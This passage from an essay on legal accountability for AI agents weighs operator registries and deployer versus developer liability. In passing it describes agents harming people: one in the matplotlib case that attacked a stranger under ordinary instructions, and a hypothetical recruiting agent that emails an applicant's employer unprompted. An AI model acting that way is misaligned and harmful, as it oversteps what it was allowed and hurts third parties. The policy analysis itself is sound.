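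The limits are harder to enforce when an agent delegates work to another company's agent. The logistics company can withdraw its request and stop paying, but it may be unable to switch off the other agent. Both companies would need to log the handover under the same reference number. Otherwise the applicant could trace the email to the second company and learn only that "a customer" had ordered it.

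These records would have made little difference to the Medicare breach. OpenAI evidently had enough records to work out what its agent had done, but it took weeks to find the incident and weeks more to report it. In the matplotlib case, a registry would have helped only if the operator had used it. GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, could require every agent to have a verified owner, but an operator could still register the agent as a human.

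A registry that published every operator's name would also expose some people who have good reasons to write software anonymously. The website could instead keep the name private and release it only under a court order or after a serious complaint. That would have given Shambaugh a way to reach the operator without publicly naming every hobbyist who runs an agent.

### Should the deployer answer alone?

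The case for holding the deployer accountable is strong from an outsider's point of view. The deployer chose the goal, gave the agent its permissions and expected to benefit. It can usually stop the agent fastest, and the applicant has only one party to contact. The argument also applies to the matplotlib operator, who set up the agent, told it not to ask and left it running for six days after the attack.

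Contract law has a version of this rule. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the recruiting agent books 12 interview rooms instead of two, the logistics company would probably have to pay. It probably wouldn't if the agent books 12,000, because the conference centre should have realised that something was wrong and asked. The rule protects people who do business with an agent, but not the applicant whose employer got the email, because the applicant had no transaction with it.

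The main argument for sharing responsibility is that the deployer may be unable to foresee what the agent will do. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for human agents and for machines is also limited, depending on what was foreseeable and what precautions people took. The developer has seen its model fail in tests and can change it for every customer. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh was struck by how tame the agent's instructions were. If ordinary instructions can make a model attack a stranger, better training by its developer might prevent more attacks than warnings to thousands of operators.

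But a developer that shares responsibility for everything its customers' agents do would have to watch those agents closely, which many customers wouldn't want. It also might not see enough to help. The matplotlib operator kept switching providers, so no single developer could have monitored the agent effectively, and a developer can't tell from a request to "collect references" whether an applicant's boss knows that she is leaving.

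Whether a failure recurs across customers is a reasonable guide to dividing responsibility. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model for recruiting. If agents at 200 of them email applicants' current employers without being told to, the developer should have to fix the model and contribute to compensation. If it happens only at the logistics company, which told its agent to get references "by any means", the logistics company is at fault. The applicant can't know which is the case, so she should be able to claim from the logistics company first and let it recover any share the developer owes. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to collect reports from all 1,000 companies, which is a good reason for Australia's reporting rule to cover deployers as well as developers.

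Deployers nobody can find remain a problem. Mills warned that a regulator may not be able to tell who was responsible, but that warning concerned financial firms, which can be found. When an anonymous operator causes harm, a law could hold the company that supplied the model responsible if it hadn't checked who its customer was, which would give suppliers a reason to check. Such a law wouldn't help when an operator runs a downloaded model on a home computer. In that case, the website that publishes the agent's work may be the only organisation able to stop the agent.
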